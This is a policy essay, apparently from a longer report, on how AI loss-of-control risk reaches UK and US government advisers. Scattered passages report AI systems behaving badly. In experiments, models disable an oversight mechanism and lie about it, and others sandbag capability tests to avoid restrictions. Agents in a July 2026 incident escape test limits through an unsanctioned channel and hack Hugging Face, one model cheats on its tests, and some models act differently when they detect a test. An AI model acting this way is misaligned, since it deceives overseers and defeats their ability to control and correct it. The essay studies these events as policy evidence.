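A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked experts directly about 2025 to 2030. They gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming companies and governments carried on as usual. A likelihood of 10 per cent scores 4 on the register, the same as a pandemic. But the survey's definition of catastrophe was much broader than Ord's and could include a loss of more than $100 billion. The format may also have raised the figures. The experts had to divide 100 points between five levels of harm, as MIT FutureTech explains, and people tend to give some points to every level. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts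 are worried than that the true likelihood is 10 per cent.

### What keeps the risk out

The short time window is the biggest obstacle for anyone who thinks the danger is more than five years away, but its length is a choice. The first National Security Risk Assessment, in 2010, covered the next 20 years, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*. Over 20 years, Ord's estimate comes to about 2 per cent if spread evenly, and the assessment would also include a danger that began in ten years' time. With a longer window, however, officials would have less confidence in every other estimate on the register.

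The requirement to describe a concrete worst case is an obstacle even if the danger is close. A department would have to say what the AI system does, to whom and for how long. If it described extinction, reviewers could dismiss this as a highly unlikely extreme. If it described something milder, such as a week without electronic payments, they could reply that the register already covers cyber attacks and technical failures with similar consequences. Under the later guidance, similarity to a more likely risk is a reason to leave a risk off the register.

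It also allows officials to exclude a risk when "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it". A worst case must be based on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often they occur. The House of Lords Library notes that experts have identified theoretical routes to loss of control, but that the likelihood and impact of such a loss are uncertain.

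This is a good reason to distrust any precise score, but a weaker reason to leave the risk off the register. A department might be unable to justify choosing a probability of 1 in 10 over a century rather than 1 in 100, but even 1 in 100 is about ten times the old minimum. Each score also comes with a confidence rating, which lets officials record their doubt. Under the later guidance, officials keep excluded risks under review, so they could later add a risk that lacks evidence now.

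### The 2021 case for reform

Ord wanted the government to change who was responsible for extreme risks as well as how it assessed them. He proposed eight small units in departments, a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks, and an independent institute to audit their work. The scheme would cost £8.26 million a year. The AI unit would have three civil servants and cost £260,000. It would follow progress in AI, support safety research and bring more technical experts into government.

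His evidence included a critique of the risk assessment, written by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, research affiliates at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that the assessment neglected risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, because it left out low-probability and emerging risks and paid too much attention to recent events. They also thought it misleading to describe a risk by what seemed reasonable to plan for. By Ord's estimates, AI is not a low-probability risk even over five years, so their criticism about emerging risks is more relevant to AI.

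The UK government accepted part of this case. In its response to the committee, it listed the recommendations it would take forward and promised to consider others further, including some of the wider structural changes. It considered the committee's recommendations alongside a separate review of the method, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023), which recommended using a range of scenarios and focusing more on impact.

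The UK government then made several changes in its *National Risk Register 2023* (2023). It assessed non-malicious risks over five years instead of two, stopped assuming in its pandemic scenario that the illness would resemble influenza, and declassified much more of the assessment. The government said the Lords inquiry had informed its review of the method, but it did not attribute any particular change to Ord or the other witnesses.

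### AI as a chronic risk

The same review made it harder for AI to get a score. From 2022 the classified assessment covered only acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response. It dropped chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The government said the change made the register more useful to emergency planners and that chronic risks needed a separate process.

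The 2023 register mentioned AI in its discussion of chronic risks but did not score it. Its examples of harm were misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, reduced economic competitiveness. The January 2025 edition listed AI among 26 chronic risks, but the analysis behind the list was still classified.

The Cabinet Office and GO-Science released a public version of the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. They had decided that probabilistic assessment worked less well for systemic, enduring risks, so they instead reviewed the literature, used scenarios and workshops to explore the future, and mapped how the risks might affect one another. The analysis therefore covers a much longer period than the register, with exercises that look 20 years ahead and beyond, but it includes no likelihoods.

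The four pages on AI concentrate on the most capable general-purpose models. They cover biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks, lost jobs and a possible arms race, and a diagram adds that AI might help someone design a bioweapon. They mention that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but do not name loss of control. This is surprising because GO-Science described loss of control in its own 2023 work on AI. The AI entry cites that work, but only on what AI systems can do.

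The word "chronic" may be part of the problem. It suits the slow effects of AI on employment, but an AI system that escaped control could do its damage in days. Such an event would happen too fast to fit the definition of a chronic risk, yet it is too uncertain for the acute register as it now works.

In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the government chose the register's scenarios to inform emergency preparedness. He added that the science department, DSIT, had its own AI risk register, which did include loss of control, but he gave no likelihoods. The following month Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged for DSIT that many experts took the possibility of loss of control seriously.

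The July 2026 edition added seven risks (Defence Online, 2026). Four concern digital systems: a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, and a "digital resilience failure" based on the global IT outage of July 2024. The others are interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. None is about loss of control of AI, and the government still classes AI as a chronic risk. It has promised a new Chronic Risks Analysis before the end of this Parliament, but the 2026 guide refers readers to the 2025 one.

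AI can still affect the scores indirectly. Whenever the government updates the register, departments must give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, make acute events worse. If AI made cyber attacks easier, for example, the likelihood score for a cyber attack could go up. This works when people use AI as a tool, but the register has no obvious entry to adjust for an AI system that acts against its operators.

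### Is an emergency register the right place?

The best argument for leaving loss of control off the register, which Jarvis hinted at, is that the register is for people who prepare for emergencies. These include England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other local responders. They can plan for a flood, but they could do little about a hostile superintelligence, and there is little point in planning for recovery if nobody would recover. The useful work on such a risk is prevention, which is mostly a job for AI developers, regulators and diplomats. Speculative entries could also make planners take the rest of the register less seriously.

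The government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital with a working generator can cope with a power cut whether a storm, a hacker or an AI system caused it. But this approach assumes that the cause won't interfere with the response. An AI system that resisted shutdown might interfere, and responders might be relying on the same networks as that system, or even on the same AI.

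These arguments justify keeping extinction off the register, but not leaving out smaller incidents. DSIT could propose an entry in which a widely used AI system acts against its operators, spreads to other computers and disrupts payments and hospitals for two weeks. That is specific enough to score, and planners could hold an exercise to find out which services can run without AI and who has the authority to disconnect the system. Extinction belongs in a longer-term assessment such as the Chronic Risks Analysis, but the assessment would need to name loss of control and give a range of likelihoods for it.

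## How does outside research reach the advisers?

Advisory offices get outside research by commissioning studies, asking the public for evidence, holding workshops and reading international reviews. They also bring in researchers as fellows, secondees and advisers, and most of the controversy is about these researchers. Many of the people who brought concern about long-term AI risk into government came from a few organisations with the same funders. Critics argue that this network decides which risks officials hear about.

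### Papers, calls for evidence and workshops

An office that commissions a paper chooses the question and the author but leaves the conclusions to the author, so an adviser can air an unusual idea without endorsing it. For example, the essays accompanying the 2014 annual report of Mark Walport, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, included one by Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord on existential risk. But officials can only commission papers from people they have heard of, on subjects they already think are worth a paper.

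Anyone can answer a call for evidence, such as the one the White House issued on AI in 2016, so these calls can bring in ideas that are new to officials. Officials still write the questions and decide what goes into the summary. A think tank that pays staff to write submissions will also answer more calls than a lecturer who has to fit them around teaching.

The results of a workshop depend heavily on whom the office invites. Peer reviewers, such as those who read GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, usually see a draft after its structure is settled, so they can correct errors more easily than they can change its direction.

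Some research bypasses the advisory offices. In summer 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, presented a paper on regulating the most capable AI models to the prime minister's special advisers and senior science officials. The centre had worked on it with people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others.

The head of an AI company may be able to reach ministers without a paper. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind briefed Rishi Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). In November 2024 he addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet, where he was introduced by Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser who was by then science minister. No advisory office controls this access, and a company head can get more of a prime minister's time than McLean had in her first three months.

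### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known international review of the research is the International AI Safety Report. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for it, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers evidence published before December 2025.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Specialists comment on early drafts, and the team then sends a combined draft to three groups: a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept. No government can remove a sentence from Bengio's report, whereas governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by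 line. The lack of a government veto probably makes the report quicker to produce and blunter, but it means that no government has committed itself to the findings. The writers make no policy recommendations.

Britain is more involved in the report than any other country. AISI supplies nine of the 14 members of the secretariat, Bengio's institute in Montreal supplies the other five, and the Crown owns the copyright. So British officials who use the report as outside evidence are using work their own colleagues helped to organise. The United States is not among the 29 countries listed as nominating panel members, although many of the writers work there and the big American AI companies reviewed the draft.

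Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They identify three conditions for it:

- **Capability.** The system can undermine human control, for example by deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans or copying itself to other computers.
- **Propensity.** It tends to use those abilities harmfully, either because somebody told it to or because it picked up goals in training that its developers did not intend.
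- **Opportunity.** People have deployed it somewhere it can do serious damage, such as a power grid or a financial system, with enough access and permissions to act.

Officials can use this breakdown without agreeing on how dangerous future AI will be. Even if they cannot measure a future model's propensities, they can find out which AI systems already have permission to move money or run code on critical networks, and restrict that permission.

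The evidence for the first two conditions comes mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for loss of control, that experts disagreed about whether extinction was plausible, and that the likelihood and timing were uncertain. They gave no probability that a department could use to score the risk for the National Risk Register.

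An annual review also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, like GO-Science, used the older estimate that AI's time horizon doubles every seven months.

Ministers have endorsed the International AI Safety Report, but decisions that depend on it are harder to find. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, each wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, which its organisers timed to inform India's AI summit the same month. There is better evidence of use in California, where experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice on advanced AI cited the first edition, among many other sources, in their June 2025 report. State legislators drew on that advice when they wrote a transparency law for AI developers later that year.

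Officials now have other reviews to choose from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk, and the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI.

### Fellowships and secondments

Advisers can ask follow-up questions of a scientist who works alongside them on a fellowship, which they can't do with a paper. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in the US government since 1973, when it sent seven to Congress. Roughly 4,000 people have held its fellowships, in fields from agriculture to space. Federal agencies pay for most of the fellows they host, and scientific societies pay for most of those in Congress. In 2023 AAAS added six congressional fellows for AI, partly with money from AI companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

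The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, is much smaller and specialises in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It trains fellows, pays them for one or two years and helps them find full-time posts in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. By the summer of 2025 it had more than 85 fellows and alumni. According to a recruitment notice at Rutgers, they have worked in the White House, the Department of War, the Department of Commerce and Senate committees.

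Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reports that salaries for 2026 start at $78,000 for junior fellows and exceed $190,000 for senior ones, and that over 90 per cent of alumni work in policy. Placing alumni in policy work may be the programme's most lasting effect, since a career in government may continue for decades after the two-year fellowship ends.

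Horizon selects the fellows and decides what their training covers, and the host decides which fellows to take and what they work on. Because the fellows are free to the host, an office with a small budget has a strong reason to accept one.

Horizon got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time and treats catastrophic AI risk as a priority.

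US tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, was the largest known donor, giving $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage giving accounts for other donors, so the filings don't show whose money it was, and outsiders can't tell how diverse Horizon's funding is beyond Good Ventures' share.

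British secondments work in a similar way on a smaller scale. Before the 2023 summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience arranged to lend its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, to the science department for one day a week. Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had told organisations in the field about his reservations over such arrangements. He argued that researchers closely connected to the bodies they want to regulate cannot expect others to trust their objectivity. Whittlestone shared the concern about AI companies dominating the discussion, but thought the answer was to involve more independent experts.

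### Jade Leung and Matt Clifford

Direct appointments give researchers the most access, and the prime minister controls the most important ones. Jade Leung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then based in Oxford, before she became governance lead at OpenAI. She left in 2023 to become chief technology officer of AISI (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). In August 2025 Starmer also made her his AI adviser. She divided her time between Downing Street and AISI, and reported to both Starmer and the science secretary (UK Government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025).

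In this role, Leung could tell the prime minister what AISI's tests had found without going through several layers of officials. The government asked her both to help bring about the benefits of transformative AI and to prepare for its impacts.

She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office, she is now vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She still advises the government, but AISI no longer has one of its own executives in Downing Street, because that link depended on one person.

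Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor, moved in the opposite direction. He was running Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology businesses, when he became the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science, in 2022. In 2023 he helped Sunak organise the AI Safety Summit and set up the taskforce that became AISI. He then wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is mostly about growth, and served as Starmer's AI adviser until July 2025.

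On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford would manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which licenses Anthropic's technology. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 7 September Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, 2026). Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

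The government had known about the job for a month. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told Onwurah in a reply that officials learned of it on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Under these safeguards, Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to Anthropic's advantage. After he resigned, the Secretary of State, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November under stricter rules, which barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report to the department every fortnight.

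Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal, which means stepping out of the relevant decisions. McDonald did not answer that question, but he expressed confidence in the safeguards and asked officials to look at strengthening the process. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee asked more broadly whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy jobs and technology companies.

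Clifford's new job is weak evidence that his earlier advice favoured Anthropic, because he took it 13 months after he stopped advising Starmer and three years after the summit. Still, advisers who expect to work for AI companies have a reason not to upset them. They also take knowledge with them when they leave. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that this can weaken the state's position when it later wants to urge caution.

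### Does a small network decide what officials hear?

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked in the offices that were drafting AI legislation. Critics it quoted feared that the fellows would put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda and draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, described the influence as covert.

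Britain had similar links. The taskforce that became AISI announced four partner organisations in September 2023, and three of them had received money from donors linked to effective altruism. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested in Anthropic.

The ties to AI companies make the objection more serious. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Several groups in the network favoured licensing advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, told Bordelon that this would entrench the few companies able to meet the requirements. On this view, fear of future AI helps the companies that build it, because they can present themselves as the only people who understand the danger. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the focus on existential risk has often drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws against these companies.

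The financial link may be getting stronger. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of safety funding, which she estimates at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November 2026. If Stan is right, many of the people who warn governments about AI will depend on funding that rises and falls with the value of the companies they warn about.

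These facts show that the network has shared funding and good access, but not that it controls what officials hear. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that the foundation had no say in choosing or placing Horizon's fellows. He pointed out elsewhere that many of the foundation's grantees supported strong regulation against the industry's wishes.

Government publications also fit poorly with the idea that this network is in control. The British government's 2025 analysis of chronic risks covered many of the harms that the critics wanted officials to take seriously, but did not name loss of control. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the Trump administration now openly attacks effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". The network seems able to get an idea heard, at least under a sympathetic government,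 but not to keep other ideas out.

Its defenders also argue that hardly anyone else had the expertise. Clifford told a conference of effective altruists in London in June 2023 that most people in policy did not know the arguments about AI risk, and he urged his audience to join the government. He was largely right about the most capable models, which few people outside the companies had tested for dangerous abilities. Many of those testers worked for organisations with the same funders.

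But knowing how to test a model is different from knowing which risks matter most. The government could have appointed more of the many academics who had studied discrimination, labour markets and the regulation of dangerous industries. The argument has also weakened. The government had to borrow experts in a hurry in 2023, but it has since had three years to train its own and to find other ways to pay for them.

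The International AI Safety Report shows that a wider selection is possible. Its writers include people from organisations close to effective altruism, but also Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of claims about imminent superintelligence. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to have modest economic effects, is a senior adviser. None of the writers lists a big AI company as an employer. The report still has conflicts of interest. For example, one remedy it describes is AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals, which Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build.

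Advisers can also declare their interests and step out of decisions that affect them. This works reasonably well for contracts and grants. ARIA could keep Clifford away from its dealings with Anthropic, and both organisations say it did. This approach works less well when the public learns of a conflict only after officials have privately approved it, as happened with Clifford. If the department had published its assessment in August, MPs could have challenged the arrangement before it took effect.

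Recusal does little to address the main objection, which is about shared beliefs. An adviser who sincerely thinks loss of control is the greatest danger has no financial interest to declare, and could hardly withdraw from every discussion of AI risk. The remedy is to appoint people who disagree and to publish who pays for them. Horizon helps by publishing a list of its fellows, but the disclosure is incomplete because some large donations come from unnamed sources.

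The third reply, that events have borne out some of the warnings, has become much stronger in 2026. Onwurah's letter about Clifford began with an incident in July, when several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. Only five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to escape human control. The hack fell well short of loss of control as they define it, but it was the kind of behaviour the network had warned about when many officials still thought it far-fetched.

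Stan reports that Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the agents' behaviour in that incident, through a $36 million grant. This is a reason to want a second investigator, although the evidence that the hack took place does not depend on Redwood.

The critics' warnings have held up too. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals were using AI for fraud and blackmail, and several studies they cite found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. An adviser in 2023 who listened only to the network would have missed some of these problems, but ignoring it in favor of its critics would have left the adviser less prepared for July 2026.

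## Why did the White House science office set superintelligence aside in 2016?

In 2016 OSTP asked experts and the public about the future of AI, including whether people might lose control of it. It then advised that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, should have little effect on current policy. OSTP thought such AI was decades away, and that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified.

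### The workshops and the call for evidence

OSTP announced the project in May 2016. It ran the work through a new subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. OSTP's director, John Holdren, managed the council, and Ed Felten, a computer scientist and deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee. Between May and July, OSTP co-hosted five public workshops, which more than 2,000 people attended.

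One of the five workshops, held at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June, was about safety and control, mainly in the engineering of systems that people would soon use. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, gave the example of a self-driving car that needs to hand over to a human driver in a construction zone on a rainy night. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists a day of technical talks before the public event. The speakers that day included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google and now the head of Anthropic. Nobody from an organisation devoted to existential risk spoke on the public day.

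OSTP published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 27 June and gave people less than four weeks to reply. The topics included "safety and control issues", according to CDT (2016), a digital rights group that responded. OSTP received 161 responses. Felten and Lyons (2016) announced in September that the office was publishing them, so anyone can check what it had heard before it gave its advice.

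### What people told OSTP

Some members of the public who responded to OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) were alarmed. One asked, "Haven't any of you seen Terminator?", and another recommended "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A truck driver pleaded against automating trucking.

Several specialists were worried for more technical reasons. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes from their responses. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies how to control very advanced AI. Its director, Nate Soares, told OSTP that the danger was that an AI system would pursue its programmed goals too well when those goals did not match what people intended. He said the concern had little to do with Hollywood robots that become conscious and rebel.

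Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known, proposed four topics that researchers could start on at once:

- **Scalable oversight:** how to make an AI system behave as intended when people can check only a little of its work.
- **Interruptibility:** how to remove a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it.
- **Reward hacking:** how to prevent a system from finding destructive shortcuts to its goal.
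- **Value learning:** how to infer what people want without asking them directly, even when they are not perfectly rational.

The professional societies were much more sceptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) told OSTP that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence, and that false perceptions of threat should not hold back research. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group thought superintelligence was decades away and might never happen. The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to a mistaken belief that machines can become sentient, which was not Soares's argument. In *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Castro and New (2016) urged officials not to succumb to "alarmist narratives".

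Opinion did not divide neatly between safety campaigners and industry. A respondent from Boeing thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

The two sides also disagreed less about policy than about the danger. Soares recommended against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and because AI could do a lot of good in the near term. He wanted the government to encourage technical research on safety and control, and Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute wanted research too. AAAI, though sceptical of the danger, also called for research on making AI safer. In one respect it was readier to intervene than MIRI, since it asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could supervise them.

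### The argument in the October report

OSTP published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 12 October. Most of it is about self-driving cars, drones, jobs, research funding and fairness. Its discussion of superintelligence takes up less than a page, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. General AI, which would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, is at least decades away.
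2. The best policies for the near to medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to prepare for the long-term risks is to work on present problems with security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on more distant ones.
4. The fears should therefore have "little impact on current policy", although they deserve some attention.

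The second premise is the most important, because if the same policies are best either way, officials don't need to know how likely superintelligence is or when it will arrive. Otherwise, the argument depends mostly on the first premise, since a distant danger at least leaves time to change course.

In *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”*, Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at Edinburgh, thought the council "wisely" ignored the idea that AI would overtake humanity, and was more worried that it had underestimated job losses.

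### Was general AI at least decades away?

In the cover letter, Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed human intelligence across the board in the next 20 years (by October 2036). Past forecasts gave the council good reason for caution. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI about 20 years away, regardless of when they were made.

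But the National Science and Technology Council also cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. If someone gave even odds by 2040 and assumed the same chance every year from 2016, the chance by 2036 would be 1 − 0.5^(20/24), or about 44 per cent. Someone who gave even odds by 2040 but thought it very unlikely by 2036 would have to put most of that probability into the last four years.

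The council called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" and noted that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely been better than coin flips. That record is a good reason to doubt the survey's date, and an equally good reason not to call general AI very unlikely within 20 years.

The council also overstated how far experts agreed. It claimed to be following the consensus of private-sector experts, but a footnote gave estimates for the arrival of general AI ranging from 2030 to centuries away. The report's companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), was more accurate. It acknowledged that there was "no general consensus", but said that most AI researchers expected general AI to take decades.

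The council's forecast that general AI was very unlikely before 2036 still has ten years to run, but it already looks doubtful. In the middle path of the 2026 scenarios from Britain's GO-Science, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, which is close to the council's definition of general AI.

### Would the policies have been the same?

The council was probably right about regulation. According to its report, respondents generally agreed that broad regulation of AI was inadvisable, and MIRI was among those who opposed it. Nobody in 2016 knew what a dangerous general system would look like. A law designed around AlphaGo, which had beaten a Go champion that March, would probably not have covered the language models that came later.

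The premise is much weaker for easier preparations, such as monitoring. The National Science and Technology Council recommended that companies keep the government informed about their progress but did not propose requiring this, even though it warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to follow. An official who thought the fears were justified would have had a strong reason to seek a reporting requirement while the companies were still publishing most of their work.

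Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to go further. His *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) proposed that the public have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and that the government detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He mocked the report for comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing, because he thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. His proposals would have been hard to carry out in 2016, but they show that someone who expected superintelligence could want quite different policies.

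Research budgets might also have differed. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The National Science and Technology Council wanted this to grow, especially for basic and long-term research, but much long-term research makes AI more capable and could bring general AI closer, which is different from studying long-term risk. The council's research plan made safety and security one of its seven priorities and called for work on keeping AI systems safe if they can modify themselves. But neither the plan nor the council's report on AI set a budget for safety. If the government had taken the fears seriously, it might have run the same kind of safety programme at ten times the size.

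The council noted that major advances in computer science often take 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to mature industrial use. If safety research is similar, work on methods for a system that arrives in 2040 had to be under way by 2025. General AI could therefore be a reason to increase spending in 2016 even if it was decades away.

The policies might also have differed on security at AI companies. Someone who expected a company to build superintelligence would want to stop criminals or a hostile state from stealing it. The council addressed its cybersecurity recommendation to federal agencies and did not ask for standards at the companies. There was little worth stealing in 2016, so the delay probably did no harm at first. But the second premise was bound to become less true as AI improved and became more worth stealing, and the council set no date for reconsidering it.

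### Do present risks prepare people for later ones?

The technical research provides the best evidence for the third premise. The council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that uses a cleaning robot as its running example. If people reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. The paper's five problems include reward hacking and scalable oversight, which were also two of the four on Bostrom's list. So a researcher could work on what worried Bostrom by studying ordinary machines, and the work would be useful even if superintelligence never came.

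Reward hacking did turn out to be a problem long before superintelligence, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests.

The premise works less well for problems that appear only once a system is capable enough to work around its controls. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, told the safety workshop that the most effective protection available was extensive testing, which meant listing the bad outcomes that could occur and writing a test for each. This is sensible for software that labels photographs but less reliable for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, as some models now do. Andrew Critch of MIRI had warned OSTP about this kind of gap, writing that machine learning researchers were used to building something to see what happened and should not build superintelligent machines that way.

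Work on present risks was therefore a good start, but someone had to notice when AI was advancing beyond what that work could address. The council planned for this.

### The milestones

OSTP asked researchers at the workshops how the government could tell that general AI might be approaching. They gave three kinds of answer, each based on a different view of how AI would develop.

| Sign of approaching general AI | Example from 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
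|---|---|---|
| Success at broader, less structured tasks | A robot that does the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person | Partly reached: AI agents can finish software tasks that take people about a week, but household robots still fall short of a person |
| One method that replaces several | A single method for work that used to need separate ones | Largely reached: the same kind of neural network handles text, images, speech and computer code |
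| Solving specific problems, above all transfer learning, or applying what a system learns in one task to others | A system that learns to translate English into Spanish, then quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry | Reached: one language model can do all of these |

Researchers named transfer learning as a challenge more often than any other, and it was largely solved by 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, write verse and produce simple programs without separate training for each. General AI did not follow immediately, so the milestone was not a precise guide to when it would arrive. But it should have prompted officials to ask whether general AI was still "at least decades" away.

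The National Science and Technology Council assigned the job of monitoring AI progress to its Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, whose members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and from seven White House offices. The subcommittee was supposed to report regularly to senior administration officials and update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed. The council did not specify what anyone should do when a milestone was reached.

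It is unclear whether the subcommittee tracked the milestones. It survived the change of president, and NITRD (2018), the federal office that coordinates computing research, still listed it two years later alongside a new Select Committee on AI. The council had asked it only to consider reporting to the public, so it may have briefed officials privately.

The council also recommended that the president's staff produce a report on AI and jobs by the end of the year, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) appeared on 20 December. This recommendation was much easier to check than the one on milestones because it had a deadline and a definite product. The milestone work was open-ended and began 100 days before a new president took office.

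### Obama's view

Barack Obama discussed superintelligence that year with the editor of *Wired* and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. They spoke at the White House in August, according to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*. The interview came out on the same day as the report (MIT News gives the date).

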